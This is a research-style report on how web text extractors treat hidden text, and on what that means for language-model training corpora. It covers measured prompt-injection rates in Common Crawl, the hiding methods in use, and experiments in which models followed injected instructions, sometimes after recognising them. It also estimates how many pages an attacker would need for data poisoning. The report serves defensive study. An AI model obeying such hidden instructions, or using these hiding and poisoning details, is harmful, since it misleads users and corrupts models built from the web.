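None of jusText's three measurements concerns visibility, so it treats a hidden paragraph of sixty ordinary words the same as a visible one with the same text. It should therefore keep all four of the example page's hidden paragraphs. But it is likely to reject short hidden labels, such as the three-word "Jump to content", as it would reject a visible button. As a result, jusText removes a good deal of accessibility text, although it has no rule for it.

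The second pass makes it harder to predict which short text the program keeps, because the decision also depends on the neighbouring text. The program can keep a useful line such as "Serves four" between two long paragraphs, and it could also keep a short screen-reader label in the middle of an article.

Reader comments written in full sentences look like article text on all three of jusText's measurements, so jusText should generally keep long comments and drop short ones like "Great post!".

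NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data, adds a similar test to another extractor, Resiliparse, which it runs through a wrapper (code that calls another program with chosen settings). NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.resiliparse* documentation page for release 26.02 shows main-content mode on, alt text off, and a required stopword density of 0.32. The soup sentence meets that threshold and the menu doesn't, but hidden prose meets it as easily as visible prose.

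### Text read from a rendered page

A program that runs inside a browser can check how stylesheets affect what is displayed. The simplest method is to save the page's `innerText`, which leaves out anything under `display: none`. This drops the paragraph hidden in its own markup and the one hidden by `site.css`, but keeps the off-screen and one-pixel paragraphs.

DOM Distiller, an article extractor built for the Chromium browser, makes fuller use of the browser by taking into account how it drew the page. According to Project Ratio's *go domdistiller*, DOM Distiller doesn't treat elements hidden from display as content, and it won't choose a very small image as an article's lead image.

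Project Ratio, a research group that studies how people produce and read news, ran DOM Distiller in automated Chrome to extract news articles. This worked but was "unbearably slow", so the group had the program rewritten in Go to run without a browser. The Go version's documentation discusses the original's checks on the rendered page under limitations and calls them a small part of how DOM Distiller works, but those checks are the part that deals with hidden text.

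A rendered crawl may also save the page's HTML after the scripts have run and pass it to Trafilatura or Resiliparse. The extractor then gets the text that scripts added, but it applies the same rules and still has no information about which text the stylesheet hides, unless the crawler saves the result of a visibility check with the HTML.

### What each tool should output

The following table shows which sentences from the example page each method should keep, based on the published rules rather than a run of the tools. Resiliparse has the settings from its reference page, and Trafilatura has its defaults. "Open" means the rules described above don't determine the answer.

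| Sentence | WET | Resiliparse, plain | Resiliparse, main content | Trafilatura | jusText | Browser's `innerText` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On screen | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| HTML comment | probably no | no | no | no | probably no | no |
| Alt text | probably no | no | no | no | probably no | no |
| Hidden in its own markup | probably yes | yes | probably no | open | probably yes | no |
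| Telling class name | probably yes | yes | open | open | probably yes | yes |
| Hidden by `site.css` | yes | yes | yes | yes | probably yes | no |
| Moved off screen by `site.css` | yes | yes | yes | yes | probably yes | yes |
| Noscript | open | no | no | no | open | no |
| Reader comment | yes | yes | open | yes | probably yes | yes |

Trafilatura's entries for HTML comments and noscript text are based on the Rust port's cleaning list, so they are a little less certain than its entry for reader comments, which comes from Trafilatura's own documentation.

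The carriers that sound most obscure matter least. These tools discard HTML comments, so an auditor who searches page source for suspicious ones is checking text that won't be extracted. The paragraph that `site.css` hides matters more, because every extractor should keep it and its markup contains nothing unusual for a reviewer or a filter to notice.

Main-content extraction reduces hidden text, mostly as a side effect of removing menus, footers and sidebars, which are full of collapsed links and screen-reader labels. The tools usually remove a hidden paragraph in a footer but keep the same paragraph inside the article, because they select text by its position and by how much it looks like prose.

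Reader comments aren't hidden text, but their row matters because outsiders write them and Trafilatura's default lets them into the corpus.

### Why the name of the tool is not enough

Two corpora built with Trafilatura can keep different text from the same page because the tool's settings differ. The user can favour precision, which makes the tool delete more, or recall, which makes it keep teasers and accept more types of element. Turning on `include_images` makes it keep image elements and copy each image's alt text along with its address. Turning on `with_metadata` adds fields such as the title, author and tags, some of which may not appear on screen. The `prune_xpath` setting lets the user add deletion rules.

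NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.trafilatura* describes a wrapper that adds its own settings for minimum sizes and repeated text and passes any other arguments to Trafilatura. If all we know about a corpus is that its text was extracted with Trafilatura, we can't tell whether a wrapper was used or which settings were applied.

The rules also change between releases. A three-line edit to Trafilatura's discard lists, recorded in GitHub's *xpath* commit, corrected the removal of reader comments and added or changed rules for suggested links and side stories. Trafilatura's older core module made one pass for link density and had a separate discard list for paywall notices, whereas the current extractor makes two passes and no longer calls a separate paywall list. None of these edits was about hidden text, but each can change whether a hidden paragraph survives, for instance if it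 sits in a block of links or in a box whose class name was just added to a discard list.

Users can also edit the lists. Trafilatura's documentation shows how to add `section` to the list of elements it deletes with their contents, or remove `aside` from that list, with one line of Python each. The change applies to every later extraction in the same process. Settling the "open" cells for a particular corpus therefore requires running the example page with the same release, call arguments and list edits that were used for that corpus.

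## How different are the texts that extractors take from the same page?

Trafilatura, Resiliparse and jusText follow different rules, so they should return different text from the same page. Several teams have run these tools on real pages and compared how much usable text each one yields and how well models trained on that text perform. None reports what share of the extracted text was hidden, so their results are only indirect evidence about hidden text.

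### How much text each tool keeps

DCLM's developers chose an extractor in 2024 after running the candidates on about 900,000 Common Crawl pages. WET text averaged 6,580 characters per page, Resiliparse's output 3,227 and Trafilatura's 2,901. Each average covers only the pages where that method produced output, so the sets of pages differ slightly. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on building an Arabic language model, also found that WET text was generally longer and noisier.

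The extra 3,400 or so characters in WET text include both visible menus and hidden labels, and the averages don't separate them. A 1990 *New York Times* list of flea markets, which the DCLM team published in all three versions, gives some idea of the mixture. The WET version contains "Skip to content" and a request to upgrade from Internet Explorer 9, which few visitors can have seen. Trafilatura and Resiliparse dropped both.

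But all three versions have the line "Continue reading the main story" in the middle of the list. It looks like a link that lets screen reader users skip an advertisement, similar to Wikipedia's "Jump to content". If so, both main-content tools kept hidden text, probably because it was inside the article. Confirming this would require the page's HTML and styles, which the comparison doesn't include.

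### Which pages survive

The choice of extractor also affects which pages end up in a corpus. Li and colleagues extracted text from the DCLM project's Common Crawl pages with Resiliparse in main-content mode, and with Trafilatura and jusText at their default settings. They then applied the same filters and deduplication to all three versions, including a quality classifier that kept the top-scoring 11%. Of the pages that remained in at least one version, 61% remained in only one.

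Deduplication accounts for part of this figure. If two pages are near-copies, one run may keep the first and another run the second, and each page then counts as kept by only one extractor. The effect is probably small, because a second round of deduplication on the combined corpus removed only 7–8% of its tokens.

On some sites, the surviving pages come mostly from one extractor. Among domains with at least 50 surviving pages, 26.7% got at least 60% of those pages from a single extractor, and 7.6% got at least 80%. If the three extractors contributed equally, each would supply a third.

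Li and colleagues then combined the three corpora, keeping one version of each page that had survived in any of them. For the combined rows below, they took Resiliparse's version if it had survived, otherwise Trafilatura's, and otherwise jusText's. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens from each corpus. CORE_V2 averages a set of standard tests on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

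| Corpus | Share kept by the classifier | Tokens available | CORE_V2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse alone | 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse alone | 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three combined | 11% for each | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three combined | 11% for Resiliparse, 15% for the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 71% compares the first row with the last, and is partly due to a looser classifier cut-off for two of the three extractors. With the same cut-off for all three, the gain is 46%. The second round of deduplication reduces the 71% to 58%. Combining extractors still looks better than loosening the cut-off for one of them, since the second and fourth rows have nearly the same number of tokens but differ by more than three points on MMLU.

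### How a few lines can decide whether a page stays

Filters keep or drop whole documents, so a small difference in the extracted text can add or remove an entire page. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) lists the cut-offs for a pipeline of common filters, including a minimum of 50 words per page and a maximum of 30% duplicate lines.

Suppose a recipe page has 20 lines of text and 12 links to other recipes, each with the invisible label "Opens in a new tab". An extractor that drops the labels returns 20 different lines, and the page passes the filter. An extractor that keeps each label on its own line returns 32 lines, 11 of which (34%) repeat an earlier one, so the filter deletes the whole page. Hidden text can also make a page pass. A notice with 45 visible words is too short, but a hidden label of ten words brings it to 55, which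 is long enough.

The quality classifier in Li and colleagues' pipeline, built with the program fastText, works from an average over the words of a document. A 30-word cookie notice barely changes that average for a long article but can change it a lot for a short one. A page close to the cut-off may therefore pass in one extractor's version and fail in another's, even if both versions contain the whole article.

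Filters can reverse the ranking of the tools. Li and colleagues got the most tokens from Resiliparse of the three, but Gowtham and colleagues found that their filters kept only 19% of its output, compared with 50% of jusText's and 43% of Trafilatura's. These are percentages of different starting amounts, and a tool that lets more boilerplate through will lose more of its output to filters. The result may also depend on whether Resiliparse ran in plain or main-content mode. The percentages need some caution, because the removals the paper lists for each filter add up to more than 100% of the input.

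### Similar test scores from different pages

The trained models scored almost the same despite these differences. When Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on half as many tokens as before, the CORE_V2 scores were 42.6 for Resiliparse, 41.9 for Trafilatura and 41.2 for jusText. When they trained smaller models three times for each of two extractors, scores for the same extractor differed by up to 1.9 points, so the gaps between tools may be due to chance.

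Gowtham and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens from each source and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks. jusText scored 44.74, Trafilatura 44.29, Resiliparse 44.02 and WET 40.57. WET had also come last in the DCLM comparison, by more than three points. Removing boilerplate therefore seems to help, but general benchmarks seem to barely distinguish the tools that remove it.

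Differences between extractors show up in tests that target the kind of text one tool keeps and another drops. jusText usually deletes tables, Trafilatura converts them to a markup format but sometimes loses the cells' contents, and Resiliparse keeps them as text separated by spaces. Li and colleagues trained models on a mix in which a fifth of the data came from pages with tables, and tested them with questions about tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's version scored 11.9, against 3.7 for Trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. No test in these studies targets hidden text, so similar scores are no evidence that two corpora contain similar amounts of it.

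### How benchmarks score an extractor

Extraction benchmarks compare a tool's output with a reference text, usually the main content that people have marked on each page, and don't involve a language model. In *An Empirical Comparison of Web Content Extraction Algorithms*, Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues (2023) combined eight such datasets, with 3,985 pages in total, and ran 14 extractors and five plain HTML-to-text converters on them. They note that "main content" has no clear-cut definition.

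Their score, a variant of ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, with or without gaps, in both the tool's output and the reference text. Precision (*P*) is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the output, and it falls when a tool keeps too much. Recall (*R*) is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference, and it falls when a tool drops too much. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

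This score treats a hidden sentence like any other surplus text. Suppose an article has 400 visible words and a hidden paragraph of 60 words in the middle. A tool that returns everything has a precision of 400/460, or 0.87, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.93. A tool that drops the hidden paragraph but also misses a visible paragraph of 60 words scores slightly lower, with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92.

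The reference text can also include content that the tools aren't meant to extract. Bournonville, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Evaluation of Main Content Extractors for Web Pages*, found that reader comments made up 48% of the reference text in Dragnet, one of the eight datasets. When they removed the comments from the reference text, Trafilatura's F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.86 and that of Readability, another article extractor, rose from 0.81 to 0.90, although the tools' output had not changed.

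Rankings from one kind of page don't carry over well to others. Bournonville and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.88 for Trafilatura on English news pages and 0.56 on Chinese ones. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 systems on recent pages of seven types. On articles, Trafilatura scored 0.92 and Resiliparse 0.87, but on forums Resiliparse led by 0.76 to 0.58. Foley's own extractor came first overall. He tuned it on the development pages behind these figures, but he also reports results on a separate test set.

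### No score for hidden text

None of these benchmarks has a separate score for hidden text. Bournonville and colleagues and Bevendorff and colleagues measure only how much the extracted text overlaps with the reference. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebMainBench, which has 7,809 pages on which people marked the main content element by element. Trafilatura and Resiliparse both score about 0.63 on it. *AICC* (2025) breaks down results on the same benchmark by difficulty and by tables, code, equations and conversations, but not by whether the text is hidden.

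Foley's benchmark comes closest to measuring how much hidden text extractors keep. For each page, it lists short boilerplate phrases that a correct extraction must not contain. Resiliparse's output included 22.8% of these phrases and Trafilatura's included 6.6%. The same method would work with phrases from hidden text, but Foley's lists don't distinguish hidden labels from visible menu items.

The reference text in Foley's benchmark may also include some hidden paragraphs. A language model drafted it from the HTML, with instructions to include only content visible in the document object model, which also contains paragraphs that a stylesheet hides. Language models then checked the draft against the HTML again, and a person reviewed the results. If hidden paragraphs remained, an extractor would lose points for leaving them out.

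### What follows for hidden text

None of these studies planted hidden text and followed it through a pipeline, so the consequences below are inferences from their results and the tools' published rules.

A hidden sentence reaches a model only if the extraction tool keeps it and the filters accept the text that the tool produces from the page. Both depend on which tool the developer chooses. According to the rules, every tool should keep a paragraph that only a separate stylesheet hides, so the main uncertainty for such a paragraph is whether its page passes the filters. The 61% figure suggests that this uncertainty is large.

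An audit of one corpus for hidden text is weak evidence about another, whether or not it finds any. If an auditor finds a hidden paragraph in FineWeb, which used Trafilatura, the same page may be missing from Nemotron-CC, which used jusText. Nemotron-CC may also contain pages that FineWeb rejected. Li and colleagues held the pages and filters constant and still found that most surviving pages were unique to one extractor. Real corpora also differ in their crawls, filters and settings, so they may overlap even less.

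Combining extractors gives hidden text more chances to enter the corpus, because only one of a page's three versions needs to pass. Li and colleagues warn that a combined corpus may similarly capture personal information and copyrighted material that a single extractor would have missed. They also rank Resiliparse's version first in their fixed order of preference because it tends to yield more text, and a longer version has more room for hidden text.

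Hidden text could make up a smaller share of the combined corpus even if its total amount grew, because the additional pages come from Trafilatura and jusText, which generally keep less boilerplate than Resiliparse. Checking this would require counting the hidden words in each version.

Bevendorff and colleagues tried stricter ensembles of extractors, which keep a run of four words only if about two thirds of the tools returned it. On the full set of pages, these ensembles scored better than any single extractor. This rule should remove text that only one tool keeps, such as a hidden label that jusText rejects as too short and Trafilatura discards by class name. It would not remove a paragraph that a separate stylesheet hides, because all the tools would probably keep it.

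Extractors based on language models may not be better at excluding hidden text. Liu and colleagues' Dripper scored 0.88 on their benchmark, far above the older tools. To save computation, it deletes style elements and every attribute except class names and `id`s before a small model classifies which blocks are main content. This removes inline `display: none` styles and `hidden` attributes, so the model receives a hidden paragraph as ordinary text unless an earlier step has removed it. *AICC* describes a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens built with Dripper, which its developers also call MinerU-HTML.

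## How much hidden text aimed at machines is on the web, and how much would a person see?

There seems to be no count of all the hidden text on the web, most of which is probably harmless. However, researchers have counted prompt injections, which are often hidden. Many of these use the same few phrases, so a program can search billions of stored pages for them without opening a browser.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

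Khodayari and colleagues carried out the most detailed of these searches. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, which covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as en.wikipedia.org). They looked for 3,963 phrases in the HTTP headers and page content. The phrases came from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, and the team added variants by swapping words, such as "commands" for "instructions".

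The search found 27,860 matches. Many were false alarms, because tutorials about prompt injection contain the same phrases as real injections. The team grouped similar matches, and two reviewers decided whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or only described or quoted one, checking representative pages in a browser. The team accepted matches in HTTP headers without this review, reasoning that such phrases were unlikely to get there by accident. It confirmed 12,075 of the matches (43%) as prompt injections, on 9,676 pages.

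That is about 8 pages per million. At the same rate, a crawl of two billion pages would contain about 16,000 such pages.

The affected pages belong to only 285 hosts, with an average of 42 injections each, so the share of pages affected depends heavily on a few sites. In a count that also includes a smaller set from other sources, one host has 2,180 injections. Another two hosts account for 1,463 pages with the same request for a story on some topic. If those two sites dropped it, the number of affected pages could fall by about an eighth. The wording is also repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of the injections.

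Site owners appear to be responsible for most of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues classed 78.4% of them as part of the site's own content and 20.1% as content that someone else had placed on a platform, such as a job advertisement. Another 1.4% came from user interactions, the route a contributor could use. The classification wouldn't distinguish an owner from an intruder who had edited the owner's pages.

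The team also sorted the injections by purpose, and some have more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override the system's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
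| Extract secrets | 13 |

Few of these injections would work as data poisoning. A request for random numbers can disrupt a system that reads the page and obeys it, but in a training corpus it is just another sentence the model learns to predict. The 1,521 promotional injections, about a tenth of the total, come closest to poisoning meant to make a model repeat certain recommendations.

### Which carriers held the instructions

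Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by IP address and so find servers that no web page links to. They searched these services only for pages that matched the phrases, so these results can't show how common injections are. The three sources together gave 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

| Carrier | Instances | Share | Can the text get into a training corpus? |
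|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | No, because an extractor receives only the HTML |
| HTML elements | 4,608 | 30% | Yes, depending on the tool's rules |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | Seldom, because most tools skip script elements |
| Comments in HTML, scripts or XML files | 675 | 4% | Unlikely, because the common tools discard them |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | Mainly if the user asks for metadata |

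Half of the instructions are in HTTP headers, which no HTML extractor reads. This suggests that they were meant for other readers, such as AI agents that receive the whole server response. Most of these headers are named X-AI or X-LLM.

These shares are for the combined collection, and Common Crawl's own mix is probably different. For example, the X-LLM header appeared on 1,017 hosts, but Common Crawl had only 285 affected hosts in total, so most of the hosts with the header must have come from the scanning services.

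Instructions in HTML elements matter most for training data. If all 3,276 pages with such instructions had come from Common Crawl, the rate would be 2.7 pages per million. That is the upper limit in this sample for pages with an instruction that an extractor is likely to read. More than half of the 4,608 instances were in `div` elements. Only one was in an image element, so alt text, which extractors handle inconsistently, hardly contributes.

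### How many a person could see

In January 2026, about three months after the crawl, Khodayari and colleagues tried to open every page that had an instruction in an HTML element and checked whether a visitor could see the instruction.

| Result | Instances | Share of 4,608 |
|---|---|---|
| Present but hidden | 2,703 | 59% |
| Present and visible | 236 | 5% |
| No longer there | 1,583 | 34% |
| Page unreachable | 86 | 2% |

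Of the 2,939 instructions that were still there, 236 (8%) were visible. The visible share of all 4,608 could be anywhere from 5%, if every missing or unreachable instruction was hidden, to 41%, if they were all visible. The missing ones may well differ from the rest, because they include expired listings and changed forms, and a site owner might be quicker to remove an instruction that visitors can see.

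The 2,703 hidden instructions met these conditions:

| Condition | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background | 2,397 | 54 |
| Covered by another element | 1,860 | 37 |
| Outside the visible part of the page | 1,802 | 131 |
| Text of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | 11 |
| Box of 1 pixel or less | 851 | 27 |
| `display: none` or `visibility: hidden` | 281 | 18 |
| Clipping | 108 | 9 |
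| Behind another layer | 29 | 3 |
| Full transparency | 20 | 3 |
| Off-screen position | 20 | 5 |

The counts add up to 8,726, so hidden instructions met more than three conditions on average. The most common combination was small, low-contrast text underneath another element.

An extractor that looks for hidden elements in a page's markup usually searches for `display: none`, `visibility: hidden` and zero opacity. At most 301 of the 2,703 hidden instructions (11%) use those methods. The rest rely on size, colour or position, so an extractor that checks only for the three styles above would let nearly all of them through. Some may still have a class name that suggests they are hidden.

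Both the contrast test and the window test can flag readable text, so some of the instructions counted as hidden were probably visible. Of those counted as hidden, 89% failed the contrast test. The window test may have flagged instructions in ordinary footers, since 69% of the 236 instructions counted as visible were at the top left of the page and hardly any were in a footer. Page authors may instead have put visible instructions at the top left because some AI systems might not read to the end of a page.

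Correcting any mistakes in the window test alone would raise the visible share from 8% to at most 18%. An instruction that failed only that test must have passed the contrast test, and only 306 of the hidden instructions did. The share could be higher if many of the low-contrast instructions were also readable, but that is less likely for the 1,358 in tiny text.

About 98% of the instructions whose visibility the team could establish were hidden, counting those in headers, comments, metadata and structured data, which visitors almost never see. That percentage fairly describes how people deliver instructions to AI systems in general. The 8% figure is more useful for training data because it covers the only group of carriers that extractors regularly read.

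### How long the instructions stay

Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive's older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages for the same phrases.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

Two thirds of the archived pages therefore already had an injection a year earlier. As a measure of how many injections last a year, this figure is too high, because the team started from pages that still had one in October 2025 and so missed injections that site owners had already removed. The visibility test instead followed instructions forward in time, and about a third of those in HTML elements were missing after only three months.

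In a corpus built from several monthly crawls, a page that stays online unchanged may be included more than once. This could happen in FineWeb, for example, if the page passed the filters, because FineWeb removed duplicates within each crawl separately.

### What models do with the instructions

To find out whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly sampled 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages. The models ranged from very small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The formats included plain text (the page with its HTML tags stripped), the raw response (the headers and the HTML), and a snapshot (a structured description of the page that an automated browser produces after rendering it).

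| Format | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The team read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page. Runs failed when the HTML or raw response was too long for the model to process at once. A failed run can't follow the instruction, so failures lower the measured rates for these longer formats, but they don't explain the difference. Excluding them raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses.

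The three smallest models accounted for 50 of the 81 cases in which a model followed injected instructions, and they followed 8% of the instructions they received as plain text. Larger models detected the instructions more often, and the closed-source models pointed them out in a quarter of their runs. But in six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

Khodayari and colleagues think models obey hidden instructions more often in plain text because it removes the signs that the instructions were hidden. In HTML, a model can detect that a sentence is in a comment or a one-pixel box and give it less weight. In plain text, the same sentence looks like part of the article. Length could also explain the difference, because an instruction makes up a much smaller share of a long HTML file than of a short text, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Few models failed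 on snapshots, which suggests that snapshots are fairly short, yet models obeyed instructions in them no more often than in HTML. This counts somewhat against length as the explanation, but snapshots may also leave out some hidden text.

The 3.9% plain-text rate may also understate how often the models obeyed instructions that were in the text. Text taken from the HTML doesn't include HTTP headers, so if some of the 100 sampled instructions were in headers, the models couldn't have seen those in plain text.

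Hidden instructions succeeded much more often in a controlled test. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built small web pages, hid an instruction in about 140 of them using one of eight methods, and gave two models both the full HTML and the visible text. They counted 41 successes (29%) for Llama 4 Scout and 22 (16%) for Gemma 9B IT. The percentages are approximate because the paper gives inconsistent totals for its pages.

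All of the successes came from metadata, HTML comments, transparent text and hidden script elements. The paper reports none for `display: none`, alt text, labels for screen readers or encoded attributes. The two studies' results probably differ partly because the instructions differed. Verma and Yadav's example told the model to write its summary in the style of a pirate, which fits the task. Many instructions on the real web tell the model to abandon its task and print nonsense, and a model may be more likely to ignore those. The test pages were also artificial, and Verma and Yadav tried only two models.

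Both experiments tested finished models reading a page, so applying their results to training is an inference. Extraction flattens a page much as the plain-text format does, but nobody asks a model in training to follow the instruction, and neither experiment tested how training on such text changes a model's later behaviour. Like a model given plain text, reviewers and filters working from extracted text lack the signs that some of it was hidden.

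### Other counts of the same thing

Google also searched Common Crawl and published the results in 2026. Its researchers looked for common phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each match was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. Like Khodayari and colleagues, they found that most raw matches were harmless, typically research papers and articles about prompt injection.

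The confirmed injections included pranks, requests that AI summaries mention certain information, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google judged these unsophisticated. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

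Google repeated the scan on several crawls and saw a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. According to Google, Common Crawl's monthly crawls vary between two and three billion pages, and the post doesn't say whether the 32% adjusts for this variation. Injections also cluster on a few sites, so a single site that adds one to every page could produce a rise of this size. The increase is decent evidence that malicious injections became more common, but too little to establish a trend.

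Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes injections that the company found in its own monitoring data. The proportions are very different from those in Common Crawl:

| Delivery method | Share of injections |
|---|---|
| Visible text | 37.8% |
| Attributes of HTML elements | 19.8% |
| Styles that stop the browser drawing the text | 16.9% |
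| Zero size | 6.5% |
| Text in the colour of its background | 4.9% |
| Off-screen position | 3.5% |
| Other | 10.6% |

Nearly two fifths of these injections were visible, compared with 8% of the surviving ones in HTML elements that Khodayari and colleagues tested. Part of the gap may come from how the two teams define "visible". Unit 42's examples of visible injections include some at the very bottom of a page, where few visitors look, and a test that counts text outside the window as hidden could classify those as hidden. The two teams also studied pages from different sources. Unit 42 used a security company's monitoring data, which reflects what the company's products scan and what its customers come across, including scam sites. Because of this, and because Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it examined, its percentages can't give a rate for the web.

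Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares scans by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Neither found signs of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint's researchers thought that the same templates on several domains pointed to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found repeated templates but drew a more cautious conclusion, since many site owners could have copied a popular template independently.

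### What the counts miss

Eight pages per million is a lower bound for explicit prompt injections. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they may have missed instructions that were disguised, newly worded or in other languages. Common Crawl has little from social media or from pages behind a login. It would also miss instructions that a site shows only to particular AI agents, and text that a script adds after the page loads. Unit 42 found injections added by scripts, but a corpus built from a static crawl wouldn't contain them either.

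The figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the amount of hidden training poison. Judging by their purposes, most of the injections counted would make poor poison, and poison doesn't need to address a machine at all. A hidden paragraph on a health site that says a certain supplement cures migraines contains no instruction and none of the 3,963 phrases, and after extraction it looks like any other medical advice. No list of phrases could find all such paragraphs, because they differ from ordinary text in being hidden from visitors. Counting them would require rendering a large random sample of pages and comparing what the browser shows with what the extractor keeps.

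A rate well below eight per million could still be dangerous. One poisoned page per million would be about 2,000 pages in a crawl of two billion, and 250 documents were enough to poison a model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. However, the 2,000 pages would first have to get through extraction, filtering and deduplication.

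## Does such text reach a training corpus and change a model?

A hidden paragraph matters for training only if it gets through extraction, filtering and deduplication and the model then learns from it. No published study seems to have followed hidden text through all these steps. Graf and colleagues came closest, but they followed reader comments, which visitors can see, so their results apply to hidden text only with adjustments.

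### The chance that a reader comment gets into a corpus

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It treats the inclusion probability as a product of three probabilities, each of which counts only the pages that passed the step before:

P(inclusion) = P(page accepts the text) × P(extractor keeps it) × P(filters keep the page)

To estimate how many pages have comments, the researchers looked for signs of comment software in the HTML of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To test whether comments survive text extraction, they replaced the comments on stored pages with planted question-and-answer pairs, 37.5 words long on average, and ran Resiliparse on the pages. It kept the planted text 71.9% of the time. They posted nothing on real websites. To check that posted comments would be extracted in the same way, they commented on private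 copies of WordPress and found the text both in the HTML and in Resiliparse's output.

For the third, they passed the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The table starts from a million crawled pages, on the assumption that someone tries to comment on all of them.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has reader comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Resiliparse keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
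| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page is in English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier accepts the page | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages. A deduplication step made no difference. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

To see whether that is enough to be dangerous, Graf and colleagues used a result from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), in which 250 documents planted a simple behaviour in language models. At a rate of 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,500 would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this volume feasible for automated commenting.

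They also compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. This overstates the attacker's reach because it compares a share of crawled pages with a share of a finished corpus. It also assumes the attacker comments on every page in the crawl that has comments, about 68 million in a crawl of two billion.

### What the estimate leaves out

The first probability is likely too high, because a page that displays comments doesn't necessarily accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without an account. If that share held for the main sample, the attempts needed would rise from about 190,000 to about 820,000. Someone willing to register accounts would need fewer. The separate count covers more pages with comments than the main sample has pages, so the two may not be comparable.

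The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had stored, with the planted text already in place. The rate on the real web could be lower, because a moderator or spam filter may delete a comment before the crawler arrives, and the crawler may not return to the page.

Another limit, which Graf and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested only one pipeline. Trafilatura has its own rules for finding reader comments, and other corpora use other filters. AI companies' own crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's.

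### Which number changes for hidden text

Only the middle probability, for extraction, depends on whether the text is hidden. Based on the extractors' rules, it should be close to zero for an HTML comment and close to one for a paragraph inside the article hidden only by a separate stylesheet. No one seems to have measured it for any carrier.

On the same pages with the same filters, hiding the text could make inclusion at most 1.4 times as likely, and it could also make inclusion much less likely. Resiliparse already kept 71.9% of the comments, so if the extractor kept every planted passage, the inclusion probability would rise from 0.13% to 0.19%. A comment that recommends the same product on thousands of blogs annoys moderators. The main advantage of hidden text for an attacker is that visitors don't see it, so nobody complains and it can stay up for many crawls.

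The first probability also changes, because it describes how easily an outsider can write on other people's pages. It doesn't apply to a site's owner or an intruder with the same access, and it would be lower for a contributor who hides text, because the site must also accept the markup that hides it.

The third probability should stay about the same for a short passage, because the filters read only extracted text.

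### Why a filter for whole pages can miss a short passage

A filter that scores whole documents keeps or drops the entire page, so a short planted passage can get through with a good article. Suppose a classifier's score were a simple average over words, with a 760-word article averaging 0.90 and a planted 40-word passage scoring 0. The page would score about 0.86, still above a cut-off of 0.65. Real classifiers are more complicated, but the fastText classifiers in Dolma 3 also average over the words before they give a score. Rules about symbols or repetition use proportions of the page, which 40 words out of 800 hardly change either.

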